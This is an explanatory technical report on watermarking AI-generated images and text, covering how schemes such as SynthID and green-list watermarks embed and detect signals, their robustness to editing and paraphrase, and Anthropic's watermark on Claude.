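# Watermarking the outputs of AI models: embedding, robustness and detection

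## What is an output watermark, and what can it show about origin?

An output watermark is a signal hidden in the text, images, audio or video that a generative AI model produces. A matching detector can read the signal later, so someone can check where an item came from after it has left the service that made it. Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry watermarks from its scheme, SynthID, whose partners include OpenAI and Nvidia (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*).

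Watermarking is older than generative AI. Andrew Tirkel and Charles Osborne coined the term "digital watermark" in 1992, and engineers later used such marks mainly to identify copyright owners and trace leaked copies of films. Early schemes hid bits in a picture's pixel values or frequency components, and neural networks became more common from about 2017, according to Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark.

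A watermark in a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, helps a developer prove that someone has copied the model, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular picture came from that model.

### One image, from generation to dispute

Suppose a ChatGPT user generates a picture of a flooded railway station. OpenAI says that supported ChatGPT images carry two signals of origin, a signed record attached to the file and a SynthID watermark in the picture itself. The user crops the picture and posts it on a social network, which recompresses it and discards the attached record. A reporter later finds the picture and asks whether it shows a real flood.

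In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the outputs of ten popular generative tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, and commonly stripped those signals afterwards. An earlier Washington Post test, recorded in the AI Incident Database, had worse results. All eight platforms removed the marker from an AI video, and only YouTube added a warning, which it placed in the clip's description.

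The watermark may still be there, because it is part of the picture. Before the user received the file, an embedder (also called an encoder) made small changes to the pixels. A secret key determines the pattern of these changes, and in most schemes nobody can add or read the mark without it. The pattern may also carry a payload, a string of bits that identifies, for example, the model or the customer. The reporter submits the copy to a detector, or decoder, which looks for the pattern and returns a score.

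Google's image system uses two neural networks trained together, an encoder that hides a mark in a picture and a decoder that finds it after the picture has changed. Much of what must be kept secret is therefore in the networks, and Gowal and colleagues list theft of the networks as a threat, along with theft of keys. This kind of watermark is called post-hoc because the encoder adds it to the finished picture. Text watermarks are usually in-generation, which means they are made by changing how the model samples or decodes its output.

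The reporter has no unmarked original to compare with the copy, so the detector has to work from the circulating copy alone, without the original or the prompt. Engineers call this blind detection. It rules out the easy method of subtracting one image from the other and looking at what remains. Instead, the mark has to stand out statistically against everything that an unmarked picture might contain.

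A zero-bit, or presence-only, watermark shows only whether an output is marked, while a multi-bit watermark also carries a payload of bits. Gowal and colleagues separate detection from decoding, so their detector can decide whether a mark is present without reading the payload. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. In principle that is enough for about 10<sup>41</sup> different codes, though a careful designer would use many of the bits for redundancy, so that misreading a few does no harm.

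Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked items that it finds, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that reported every item as marked would have a perfect TPR. Researchers therefore fix the FPR at a low value and measure the TPR there. Even an FPR of 0.1% means about a thousand false positives per million unmarked items.

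Robustness, the ability of a mark to stay detectable after the content has changed, also has to be qualified by the kind of change. A benign modification, such as resizing, cropping or compression, is made for ordinary reasons. An adversarial modification is meant to remove, forge or alter the mark. The same crop can be either, depending on its purpose, but the two kinds call for different tests. For benign edits, Gowal and colleagues ask how the detector performs on average over random edits of reasonable strength. Against an adversary, the worst case matters more, since an attacker with access to a detector can try many edits and keep the one that works.

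### Metadata, fingerprints and classifiers

The reporter could also look for evidence of other kinds, and each kind fails in its own way.

| Method | What the checker examines | What a match can establish | How the evidence gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output watermark | A signal inside the content | A system that uses this mark probably processed the item | Heavy editing, deliberate removal, too little material |
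| Signed metadata | A record attached to the file | Who signed the record, and what the signer stated about origin and edits | Screenshots, file conversion, uploads that strip it |
| Fingerprinting | Similarity to stored descriptions of past outputs | The item closely resembles an output that the provider logged | Expired storage, edits that make the copy too dissimilar |
| Classifier | Traits typical of AI content | The item looks like AI output, from no particular source | Edits that blur the traits, more realistic generators |

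Signed metadata holds the most detail. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see the records under the name Content Credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that the signer attaches a record of how the file was made and later edited, then signs the record cryptographically, so that tampering with it breaks the signature.

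But a record attached to a file can be lost, and someone who wants to deceive can remove it before posting. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter removal, checkers would have to treat a missing record as grounds for suspicion, and all content, including genuine photographs, would then need one. The web is currently far from meeting that condition.

Even an intact provenance record doesn't show that the content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content represents real events truthfully. A staged photograph, for example, can have a valid credential. Similarly, a watermark in the picture of the flooded station doesn't show whether the station flooded.

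Fingerprinting leaves the image untouched. The provider computes a compact description of each output, stores it, and later searches the store for near matches. Because the file contains nothing for a platform to strip, fingerprinting is a useful complement to watermarking. Its costs grow with the store, and so do its false matches, because each added entry is another chance for an unrelated picture to look similar. Gowal and colleagues conclude that a provider can keep the descriptions only for a limited time, so an old output may have no entry. Young and colleagues do not think fingerprinting can support high-confidence validation, but they think it could help people manually examine high-risk cases.

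The main advantage of a classifier is that it needs no cooperation from the company whose model made the image. It estimates whether an image is AI-generated from patterns learned from examples. Gowal and colleagues regard such detectors as generally less reliable than watermarks and expect their task to get harder as generators improve, though Google, where they work, has a stake in that comparison. They also argue that even a perfect classifier would not show which system made the item.

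Some companies also use visible marks. Snapchat, for example, overlays a small ghost icon on its AI images (*AI Watermarking*, 2026). Viewers can see these marks without a detector, but cropping can remove them, and software can now erase many of them automatically.

### Quality, robustness and payload size

A designer would like a mark that nobody can see, that survives editing and that carries many bits. Getting more of one usually means accepting less of another. Gowal and colleagues state the problem as an optimisation, which in slightly adapted notation is

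$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c,\tau}\big[\,\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x,c))),\,c\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(x,f(x,c)\big)\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is an image and *c* the payload. The encoder *f* produces the marked image, τ is a random edit such as a crop, and the decoder *g* tries to recover *c* from the edited image. The loss ℓ measures the decoder's errors, averaged over many images, payloads and edits. To preserve quality, the condition on the right limits the visible difference between the marked image and the original, under some measure *d*, to at most ε.

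With a larger ε, the encoder can make stronger changes, which survive more editing but which people may notice. With a longer *c*, the encoder must fit more distinctions into the same allowance, and with a wider range of edits τ, changes of the same size must survive more kinds of editing. A signal is also easier to hide in the texture of a crowd scene than in a logo with two flat colours. Gowal and colleagues point out that a provider can improve the overall balance by leaving some difficult images unmarked, but the detector will then miss those images.

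They compared eight systems by applying 30 common edits to 10,000 photographs, with the FPR held at 0.1%. StegaStamp, an academic system from 2020, had a TPR of 100% under added noise but only about 25% after spatial edits, and human raters found more visible artifacts in its images than in those of any other system. SynthID-O had a TPR of 99.98% over all the edits and the fewest visible artifacts.

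Google ran these tests on its own product. The systems differ in training, image size and payload, so the figures do not isolate the trade-off. WAM, a rival system, carries only 32 bits, yet its decoder read just 90.62% of them correctly, while SynthID-O's decoder read 99.59% of its 136 bits correctly. Better design can evidently improve all three properties together. The trade-off applies when a designer has already made those improvements and still wants more of one property.

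Payloads are also more fragile than the evidence that a mark is present, so a detector can detect a mark with high confidence yet fail to recover the code for the model or customer. If bit errors fell independently, an accuracy of 99.59% per bit would mean that all 136 bits were correct only about 57% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because accuracy varied a good deal with the type of edit, so the errors must cluster in the worst-damaged images. Error-correcting codes would raise it further.

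### What a positive or negative result means

If the detector finds the mark in the reporter's copy, a system using that watermark probably processed the image. The result could also be a false positive or come from forgery, in which someone makes other content appear to carry the mark.

A detected watermark shows that an AI model processed an item, which is a weaker claim than that the model created it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people often use its model Claude to proofread or translate, and that the output can carry a mark even though the ideas and text came from elsewhere. The Next Web (2026) noted that the mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* similarly says that a mark in an image means Google's AI created or edited all or part of it. A photograph of a real flood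 could carry the same mark as an invented scene if someone had used an AI tool to remove a litter bin from it. As OpenAI tells users, a positive result also does not show who made the item, why they made it, or whether the context is right.

A negative result is weaker evidence still, and does not show that a person made the picture. The image may predate the marking system, or come from a product that does not support it or from another company's model. Cropping, compression or noise may also have degraded the mark. In October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public SynthID detector for content from Google and its industry partners. The detector covers four companies, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), so a negative result does not rule out models from other companies.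 Text watermarks can also be missed because short passages give too weak a signal and paraphrasing can destroy it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

Google's guidance on what a missing watermark shows is inconsistent. Google tells users that if the Gemini app detects no SynthID mark, then Google AI did not create or edit the image. Later on the same page, it says that a mark may go undetected after many alterations, which is the safer statement to rely on. Google also says the result can be unclear when an image has too little detail or an edit was very small.

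A missing mark is some evidence that a particular service did not make an image, if that service marks everything it makes and its mark nearly always survives the edits in question. The missing mark does not change how likely the other sources, including human photographers, are relative to one another.

In *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, Fernandez, Level and Furon call robustness "not truly problematic" and consider how to use and trust detection results a more serious open question. Gowal and colleagues disagree, at least where adversaries are involved, and describe robust watermarking as an extremely challenging problem. For benign edits to images, the SynthID-O figures lend some support to Fernandez, Level and Furon's view of robustness.

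### Run-time and forensic detection

The reporter's check is an example of forensic detection, in which someone later examines a particular item. The examination is meant to support a stated conclusion about the item's origin. Run-time detection is an automated check that a service makes while it generates, receives, indexes or shows content. If the social network had run a detector when it received the picture, it could have added a label before anyone asked. Gowal and colleagues expect services to run decoders far more often than encoders, eventually on most of what people share on the web, so speed matters a great deal in run-time detection. An examiner with one disputed picture can take longer and bring in other evidence. OpenAI supports both kinds of detection, with a web page that checks a single uploaded file and a programming interface for building checks into other products.

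Usage of these terms varies. Fernandez and colleagues treat "forensics" as an alternative to watermarking, whereas forensic detection as defined here may well rely on a watermark. Gowal and colleagues use "ad-hoc" for what this report calls an in-generation watermark. *AI Watermarking* groups C2PA records under "metadata watermarks", although they accompany the content and are not embedded in it.

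## How is a watermark put into text while a model writes it?

An encoder can slightly shift millions of pixel values in an image without anyone noticing, but even one changed letter in a text is a visible typo. Software can watermark a finished text by swapping synonyms or inserting special Unicode characters, but both methods can leave noticeable traces, according to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Watermarks for language models therefore usually work earlier, while the model is choosing its words.

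A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so that token *k* with logit *l<sub>k</sub>* has the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word is unlikely to be "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and ordinarily a random number determines which is used. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 50%, "grey" 30%, "windy" 15% and "wet" 5%.

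A watermark biases or replaces that random draw. Software runs a secret key and the last few tokens through a hash function to produce a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and tokens. The seed then influences which token comes next. Someone with the key can later check for the watermark without the model, by recomputing the seeds from the text and testing whether the words match them more often than they would by chance.

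### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the seed to sort the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. Each step of generation goes as follows:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. A hash of the preceding token seeds a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
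4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws the next token.

With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green token's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red token starts with a probability of 99% and green tokens share the remaining 1%, the red token still has a chance of about 93%. The bias therefore has less effect when the model strongly favors one token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a simpler "hard" version that bans red tokens, which can prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is on the red list.

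To test a text, a detector rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green with a share γ of the tokens. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the score is

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count expected by chance. In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 130, *z* = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed. The detector therefore flags this passage as watermarked, but would not if it had two fewer green tokens.

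In a test of the method, a small model, OPT-1.3B, wrote about 500 passages of 200 tokens as continuations of news text. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector identified 98.4% of the passages as watermarked. In most of the passages that the detector missed, the model had little choice of words, and it had memorised some of these passages from human writing.

Repetition can distort the count of green tokens. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name twenty times contains twenty green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

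Adding δ to the logits changes what the model tends to write. With a large δ, the model will often choose a slightly worse word over a better one because only the worse one is green.

### Aaronson's keyed random choice

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed leaving the model's probabilities alone and changing only the source of the randomness. In a November 2022 account quoted in *Watermarking text in LLM outputs*, Aaronson said that OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype.

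In Aaronson's scheme the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token *i* a number *r<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

$$r_i^{\,1/p_i}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model assigned to the token. Suppose the key gives "overcast" the number 0.40, "grey" 0.72, "windy" 0.60 and "wet" 0.90. Raised to the powers 2, 3.33, 6.67 and 20, these become 0.16, 0.33, 0.03 and 0.12, so the software writes "grey". "Wet" had the highest number, but its low probability produced a large exponent, which shrank it.

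Averaged over keys, this rule preserves the model's distribution exactly. The token with the largest *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*p<sub>i</sub>*</sup> is also the one with the smallest −ln(*r<sub>i</sub>*)/*p<sub>i</sub>*. If the numbers are uniformly random, −ln(*r<sub>i</sub>*)/*p<sub>i</sub>* follows an exponential distribution with rate *p<sub>i</sub>*, and token *i* has the smallest value with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. Across all possible keys, "grey" therefore still follows "cold and" 30% of the time.

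The mark is detectable because the winning tokens tend to have high numbers. When two tokens are equally likely, the winner's number averages two thirds, whereas the number of a token chosen without the key would average one half. Over hundreds of tokens, a detector with the key can detect this difference.

The phrase "on average over keys" matters because a provider normally runs one key, and with one key the same context always yields the same word. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that replies to a repeated prompt therefore become more alike. They say this reduces diversity across responses without making any single response worse, and that implementers lessen the effect by varying the seed.

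### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text also draws its candidates from the model's own distribution, but it chooses among them by a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues hash the last four tokens with the key to make the seed. Each round of the tournament has its own function (*g*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub> and so on), which uses the seed to assign a 0 or a 1 to each token in the vocabulary.

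A three-round tournament needs eight entrants, which the software draws from the model's distribution with repeats allowed. For the weather sentence, the draw and the scores might look like this:

| Word | Model's probability | Times drawn | *g*<sub>1</sub> | *g*<sub>2</sub> | *g*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 50% | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 30% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
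| wet | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The software pairs the entrants at random. The higher score wins each match, and the software breaks ties by chance. For example, the pairs in round one might be overcast–grey, overcast–overcast, windy–overcast and grey–wet. Under *g*<sub>1</sub>, the winners are grey, overcast, windy and grey. In round two, under *g*<sub>2</sub>, overcast beats grey and windy beats grey. In the final, under *g*<sub>3</sub>, overcast beats windy, so the model writes "overcast".

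The winning word's scores are 0, 1 and 1, which average two thirds. To test a text, the detector recomputes these scores for every token and averages them. Unmarked text should average about one half, and marked text somewhat more.

For matches between two entrants, one line of algebra captures the effect of a round. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of token *x* before the round, and *P*<sub>1</sub> is the combined probability of all tokens whose score in that round is 1, then the probability afterwards is

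$$p'(x) = p(x)\,\bigl(1+g(x)-P_1\bigr)$$

In round one of the example, "grey" and "windy" score 1, so *P*<sub>1</sub> = 0.45. The probability of "grey" rises from 30% to 46.5%, and that of "overcast" falls from 50% to 27.5%. Another key might reverse these changes. Over all keys, *g*(*x*) and *P*<sub>1</sub> both average one half, so the bracketed factor averages 1 and each word's average probability equals its original probability. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion.

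The guarantee fails when a match has three entrants. If they are "overcast", "overcast" and "grey", an unmarked random pick would choose "overcast" two times in three. Under the tournament rule, "overcast" wins only seven times in twelve, because its second entry doesn't help when the two words' scores differ. Three-entrant matches make a stronger mark but distort the text, and Dathathri and colleagues offer them as an option when detection matters more than quality.

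Most of the experiments used 30 rounds. Drawing the entrants one by one would then take more than a billion draws per token, so efficient software computes the changes in probability directly. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the 30 rounds made generation 0.57% slower. Later rounds add less to the watermark than earlier ones because each round leaves less randomness in the choice of word.

A watermark that doesn't distort the distribution of a single token can still distort that of a whole response. If the same four tokens recur, the same seed pushes towards the same next word, and the text can fall into a loop. SynthID-Text therefore leaves a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already appeared together in the response. Dathathri and colleagues show that, with this precaution, a whole response has the same distribution as it would without the watermark, on average over keys.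 In their tests, SynthID-Text was also easier to detect than Aaronson's method at the same text length, most clearly where the model had little choice of words.

### Undetectability

Cryptographers have a stricter standard, which Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir formulated in 2023. A watermark is undetectable in their sense if nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even by querying it many times and analysing the answers with any efficient algorithm. Written for an algorithm *A* that outputs 1 when it believes the model is marked, the condition is

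$$\bigl|\Pr[A^{\text{marked}}=1]-\Pr[A^{\text{unmarked}}=1]\bigr| < \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here λ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and "negl" is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) likewise requires the condition to hold against every polynomial-time adversary. The condition implies that the watermark can't reduce quality in any way that an efficient test could detect, since that test would also reveal the watermark.

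Neither Aaronson's rule nor SynthID-Text automatically meets this standard, because the same context can occur more than once. An outsider can prompt a model hundreds of times to repeat a fixed phrase and then choose freely among a few words. If the model reliably favours "plums" after one phrase and "dates" after another, it may be using a watermarking key.

The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir prevents this by delaying the watermark. According to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), the model writes unmarked text until that text has enough entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices were, and the text then seeds the watermark. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) defines the empirical entropy of a text as −log of the probability that the model would write it, which is roughly the number of random bits that went into it. A stretch with 20 bits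 would recur about once in a million attempts, and one with 128 bits practically never, so an outsider can't collect repeated choices under the same seed.

This scheme leaves the opening of the text unmarked and, according to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, generates text slowly, which may make it hard to use in practice. In the basic version, an edit to the stretch of text used as the seed can also destroy the watermark. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* describes a watermark that is both undetectable and robust, based on codes that look random to anyone without the key and tolerate some errors.

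Experiments as well as theory show that SynthID-Text is not undetectable. ETH SRI's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* reports that outsiders can detect the watermark by querying a model if they can work out how many preceding tokens are used to compute the seed.

Testing for a watermark is harder on a commercial product. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026). None of ten initial set-ups detected a watermark. In a redesigned test, the number placed before a choice of fruit shifted the probability of the model's choices by up to 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But the watermarked model refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the numbers, so the result was inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.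 An unwatermarked open model also showed a shift of 0.59 in the same kind of test.

Later evidence tends to support a watermark. After Anthropic watermarked the two comparison models, one of them showed a shift of the same size and pattern, with no refusals. An outsider still needed comparison models, thousands of queries and some luck with timing to reach this tentative conclusion.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

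All of these methods need more than one plausible next token. In the tournament formula, a token with probability 1 makes *P*<sub>1</sub> equal to its own score, so the bracket is 1 and the round changes nothing. In Aaronson's rule, that token is chosen whatever number the key gives it. A green list almost never changes the choice either, unless δ is very large. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's most famous work, in whose title only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia", so the watermark can't affect the choice of word.

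With a green list where γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, about 88% of the model's choices will be green where many words are about equally likely. If all 200 tokens of a passage were such free choices, the expected detection score would be about 10.8. If only 40 were free and context determined the other 160, those 160 would be green half the time by chance. The expected number of green tokens would then fall to about 115 and the score to about 2.2, well below the threshold of 4. With the same proportion of free choices, the passage would need about 690 tokens to reach an expected score of 4.

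Quotations are an extreme case. A model that reproduces a famous speech correctly writes the same words as a person would, so the words alone cannot show a detector which of them copied it. Short factual answers are nearly as constrained, as is much code, where syntax and earlier variable names determine what comes next.

Nemecek and colleagues tested how well watermarked code can be detected by running the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 364 programming problems. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, so 0.5 means guessing. It was 0.55 and 0.57 for code, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for answers to open-ended questions. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without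 the watermark. The programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

Text may become harder to watermark as AI models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to predict the next token with more certainty, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range of likely tokens further. A low temperature setting also concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a watermark key cannot affect the choice.

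### Light editing, paraphrase and translation

A detector can miss many watermarked passages even before anyone edits them. In tests on open-ended questions, Nemecek and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. For both models, it found 39% of marked passages that were 200 tokens long and 56% to 59% of those that were 400 tokens long.

These rates are much worse than the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues achieved in 2023 on passages of 200 tokens, under a far stricter limit on false positives. But that test used a strong bias that distorts the text, and a small model that had more freedom in continuing a news story. Nemecek and colleagues used the setting that preserves the distribution, on newer models trained to follow instructions. They also used the simplest detector, which averages the scores; a trained detector might do better. The newer figures are still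 a better guide to what a provider can expect if it won't lower text quality to make the watermark easier to detect.

Light editing weakens the mark at the words it changes and at some of the words that follow. If the seed depends on the previous four tokens, changing one token spoils its own score and those of the next four. Replacing one token in ten at random would then leave about 59% of the tokens with a usable score (0.9<sup>5</sup>), compared with 81% for a green list seeded by one preceding token. Seeding from more tokens makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out but easier to damage by editing.

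A longer text can make up for the loss, because the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the length. If 59% of the score remains after editing, the text would need to be nearly three times as long to restore the original score. By the same rough calculation, replacing one token in fifteen of a 400-token passage would lower its detection rate to about that of 200 unedited tokens, which was 39% in tests by Nemecek and colleagues.

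A strong mark in a long text can survive more edits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green. If someone who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way, 600 green tokens remain and the score is still 6.3. To remove the mark, that person would have to change roughly a quarter of the tokens, and an editor who doesn't know the lists would have to change more.

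Paraphrasing weakens a watermark because a second model or a person chooses most of the words again without the key. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, found SynthID-Text vulnerable to paraphrasing and other changes that preserve the meaning. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from their review of the research that paraphrasing with a second model substantially reduces the signal in each token, and that the watermark does not survive translation. Translation leaves almost none of the original tokens for a detector to score.

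It is harder to estimate how often a paraphrased text of a given length escapes detection. Published tests differ in text length, rewriting method and false positive rate, so Nemecek and colleagues consider results for different schemes not comparable. A mild paraphrase that keeps whole clauses may leave enough of the watermark to detect in a long report, but probably not in a single paragraph.

### Claude's watermark

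Anthropic has watermarked the text of new Claude models since August 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act. It describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which descends from Aaronson's proposal. According to Anthropic, the key and a few preceding words determine choices such as whether Claude writes "overcast" or "grey". The watermark doesn't always favour the same word, and it doesn't make Claude pick an obscure word like "nubilous" that it would hardly have considered otherwise.

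The company compares this to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are, for practical purposes, as random as die rolls, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out that the moves came from its digits.

Anthropic applies the mark to text from supported models, both in all its own products and when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It has since extended the mark to many older models. Anthropic warns that text from six of these, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings that limit which tokens the model may draw.

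Anthropic says that the method has no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's outputs. It cites its own internal tests, which found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and Google's experiment with Gemini. In that experiment, Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses to live queries. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference.

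Outside evidence on ordinary prose supports this. Nemecek and colleagues generated watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 500 prompts, then another unwatermarked set with a different random seed. The watermark changed the prose no more than the new seed did. For code, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 0.4 percentage points on Gemma, which is within the noise, and fell by 3.1 points on Llama.

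However, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published in September 2026, reports that SynthID-Text can change how a model behaves, including what it refuses and how it uses tools, depending on the model and the key. Lasso Security, which sells AI security products, tested SynthID-Text on six models but did not test Anthropic's undisclosed version on Claude. The finding is compatible with unchanged average quality. The distribution stays the same on average over keys, but a provider uses particular keys, and a given key may make a given decision more or less likely. User ratings would hardly show these changes if they went in different directions on different requests.

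Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the task and on the strength of the watermark. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) found that two watermarking schemes interfered with the training that makes models safe and useful. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) found that watermarking can introduce factual errors even when the model is given the correct facts and answers correctly without the watermark. But *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) found that accuracy on medical benchmarks barely dropped with most of the watermarks and models it tested. For models that reason at length before answering, it suggests watermarking only the final answer, which prevented the degradation it did find.

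The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's statement well for the readability of prose, but less well for everything a model does. Settling the question for Claude would require matched outputs with and without the watermark, which Nemecek and colleagues want Anthropic to release. They note that outsiders don't know which configuration Anthropic uses or how strong the watermark is.

Anthropic also says that nothing in the watermark or its key identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. The published SynthID-Text method is consistent with this, since it carries no payload. But a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by finding the key that matches. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can distinguish separate keys from a single shared key. Only an independent audit of how Anthropic assigns its keys could show which it uses.

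Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams that using Claude to clean up a press release could leave an AI signature in it. Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses. When Claude corrects grammar and punctuation, it generates the whole text again but copies nearly every token from the original. Only the corrections can carry the watermark, and Anthropic says there might be too few of them for it to be detected.

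Green-list arithmetic supports this, even with a strong bias. Twenty free choices in a text of 600 tokens would add about eight green tokens to the 300 expected by chance, giving a score of about 0.6. If Claude rewrites whole sentences, the number of free choices grows quickly and the text may become detectable.

A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. If someone translates a marked English text with a tool that doesn't add a watermark, the result will probably show no mark.

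## How is a watermark put into generated images, audio and video?

A language model makes a random choice at every token, so a text watermark can build up over hundreds of small choices. Most image generators make nearly all of their random choices at once, before they start forming the picture.

These generators are diffusion models, the dominant kind of generative model according to Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*. During training, software adds random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. Generation then goes the other way:

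1. The software draws a block of random numbers, the starting noise, from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. The network estimates the noise in the block and removes a little of it, guided by the prompt. It repeats this for perhaps 50 steps.
3. A second network, the image decoder, turns the cleaned block into pixels.

Researchers still test many watermarks on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model from 2022. In this model, the block holds 16,384 numbers, and the image decoder expands it into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

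A provider can put a watermark into the noise from which an image is generated or into the image decoder. Other methods mark the tokens of image models that work like language models, choose among several finished pictures, or alter the finished picture with a separate encoder. Where the mark is added determines who can add it, how it affects the pictures and how much computation detection takes.

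### Patterns in the starting noise

If the software adds no further randomness, the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture of the same subject. In a picture of a flooded railway station, for example, the platform might be further to the left or the water might be higher. A pattern in the starting noise therefore affects the picture's composition without anyone altering the finished pixels.

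*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea. Its method takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves, and overwrites a small disc of low-frequency values with a secret pattern, the key. It then converts the result back into noise and generates the picture as usual. In one version, the key is a set of concentric rings, each with a constant value. Rotating the picture also rotates its Fourier transform, but the rings look the same afterward. A disc of zeros tolerates more kinds of editing but departs further from natural noise and gives the provider only one possible key. A disc of random numbers is closest to natural noise but lacks the rings' protection against rotation.

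To read the mark, a detector has to recover the starting noise, which it does by running the model backwards. In the sampling method that Wen and colleagues use, called DDIM, the network looks at the noisy image *x<sub>t</sub>* at step *t* and estimates its noise, ε(*x<sub>t</sub>*). Subtracting this noise gives an estimate *x̂*<sub>0</sub> of the finished image. The software then mixes the two again, with slightly less noise than before:

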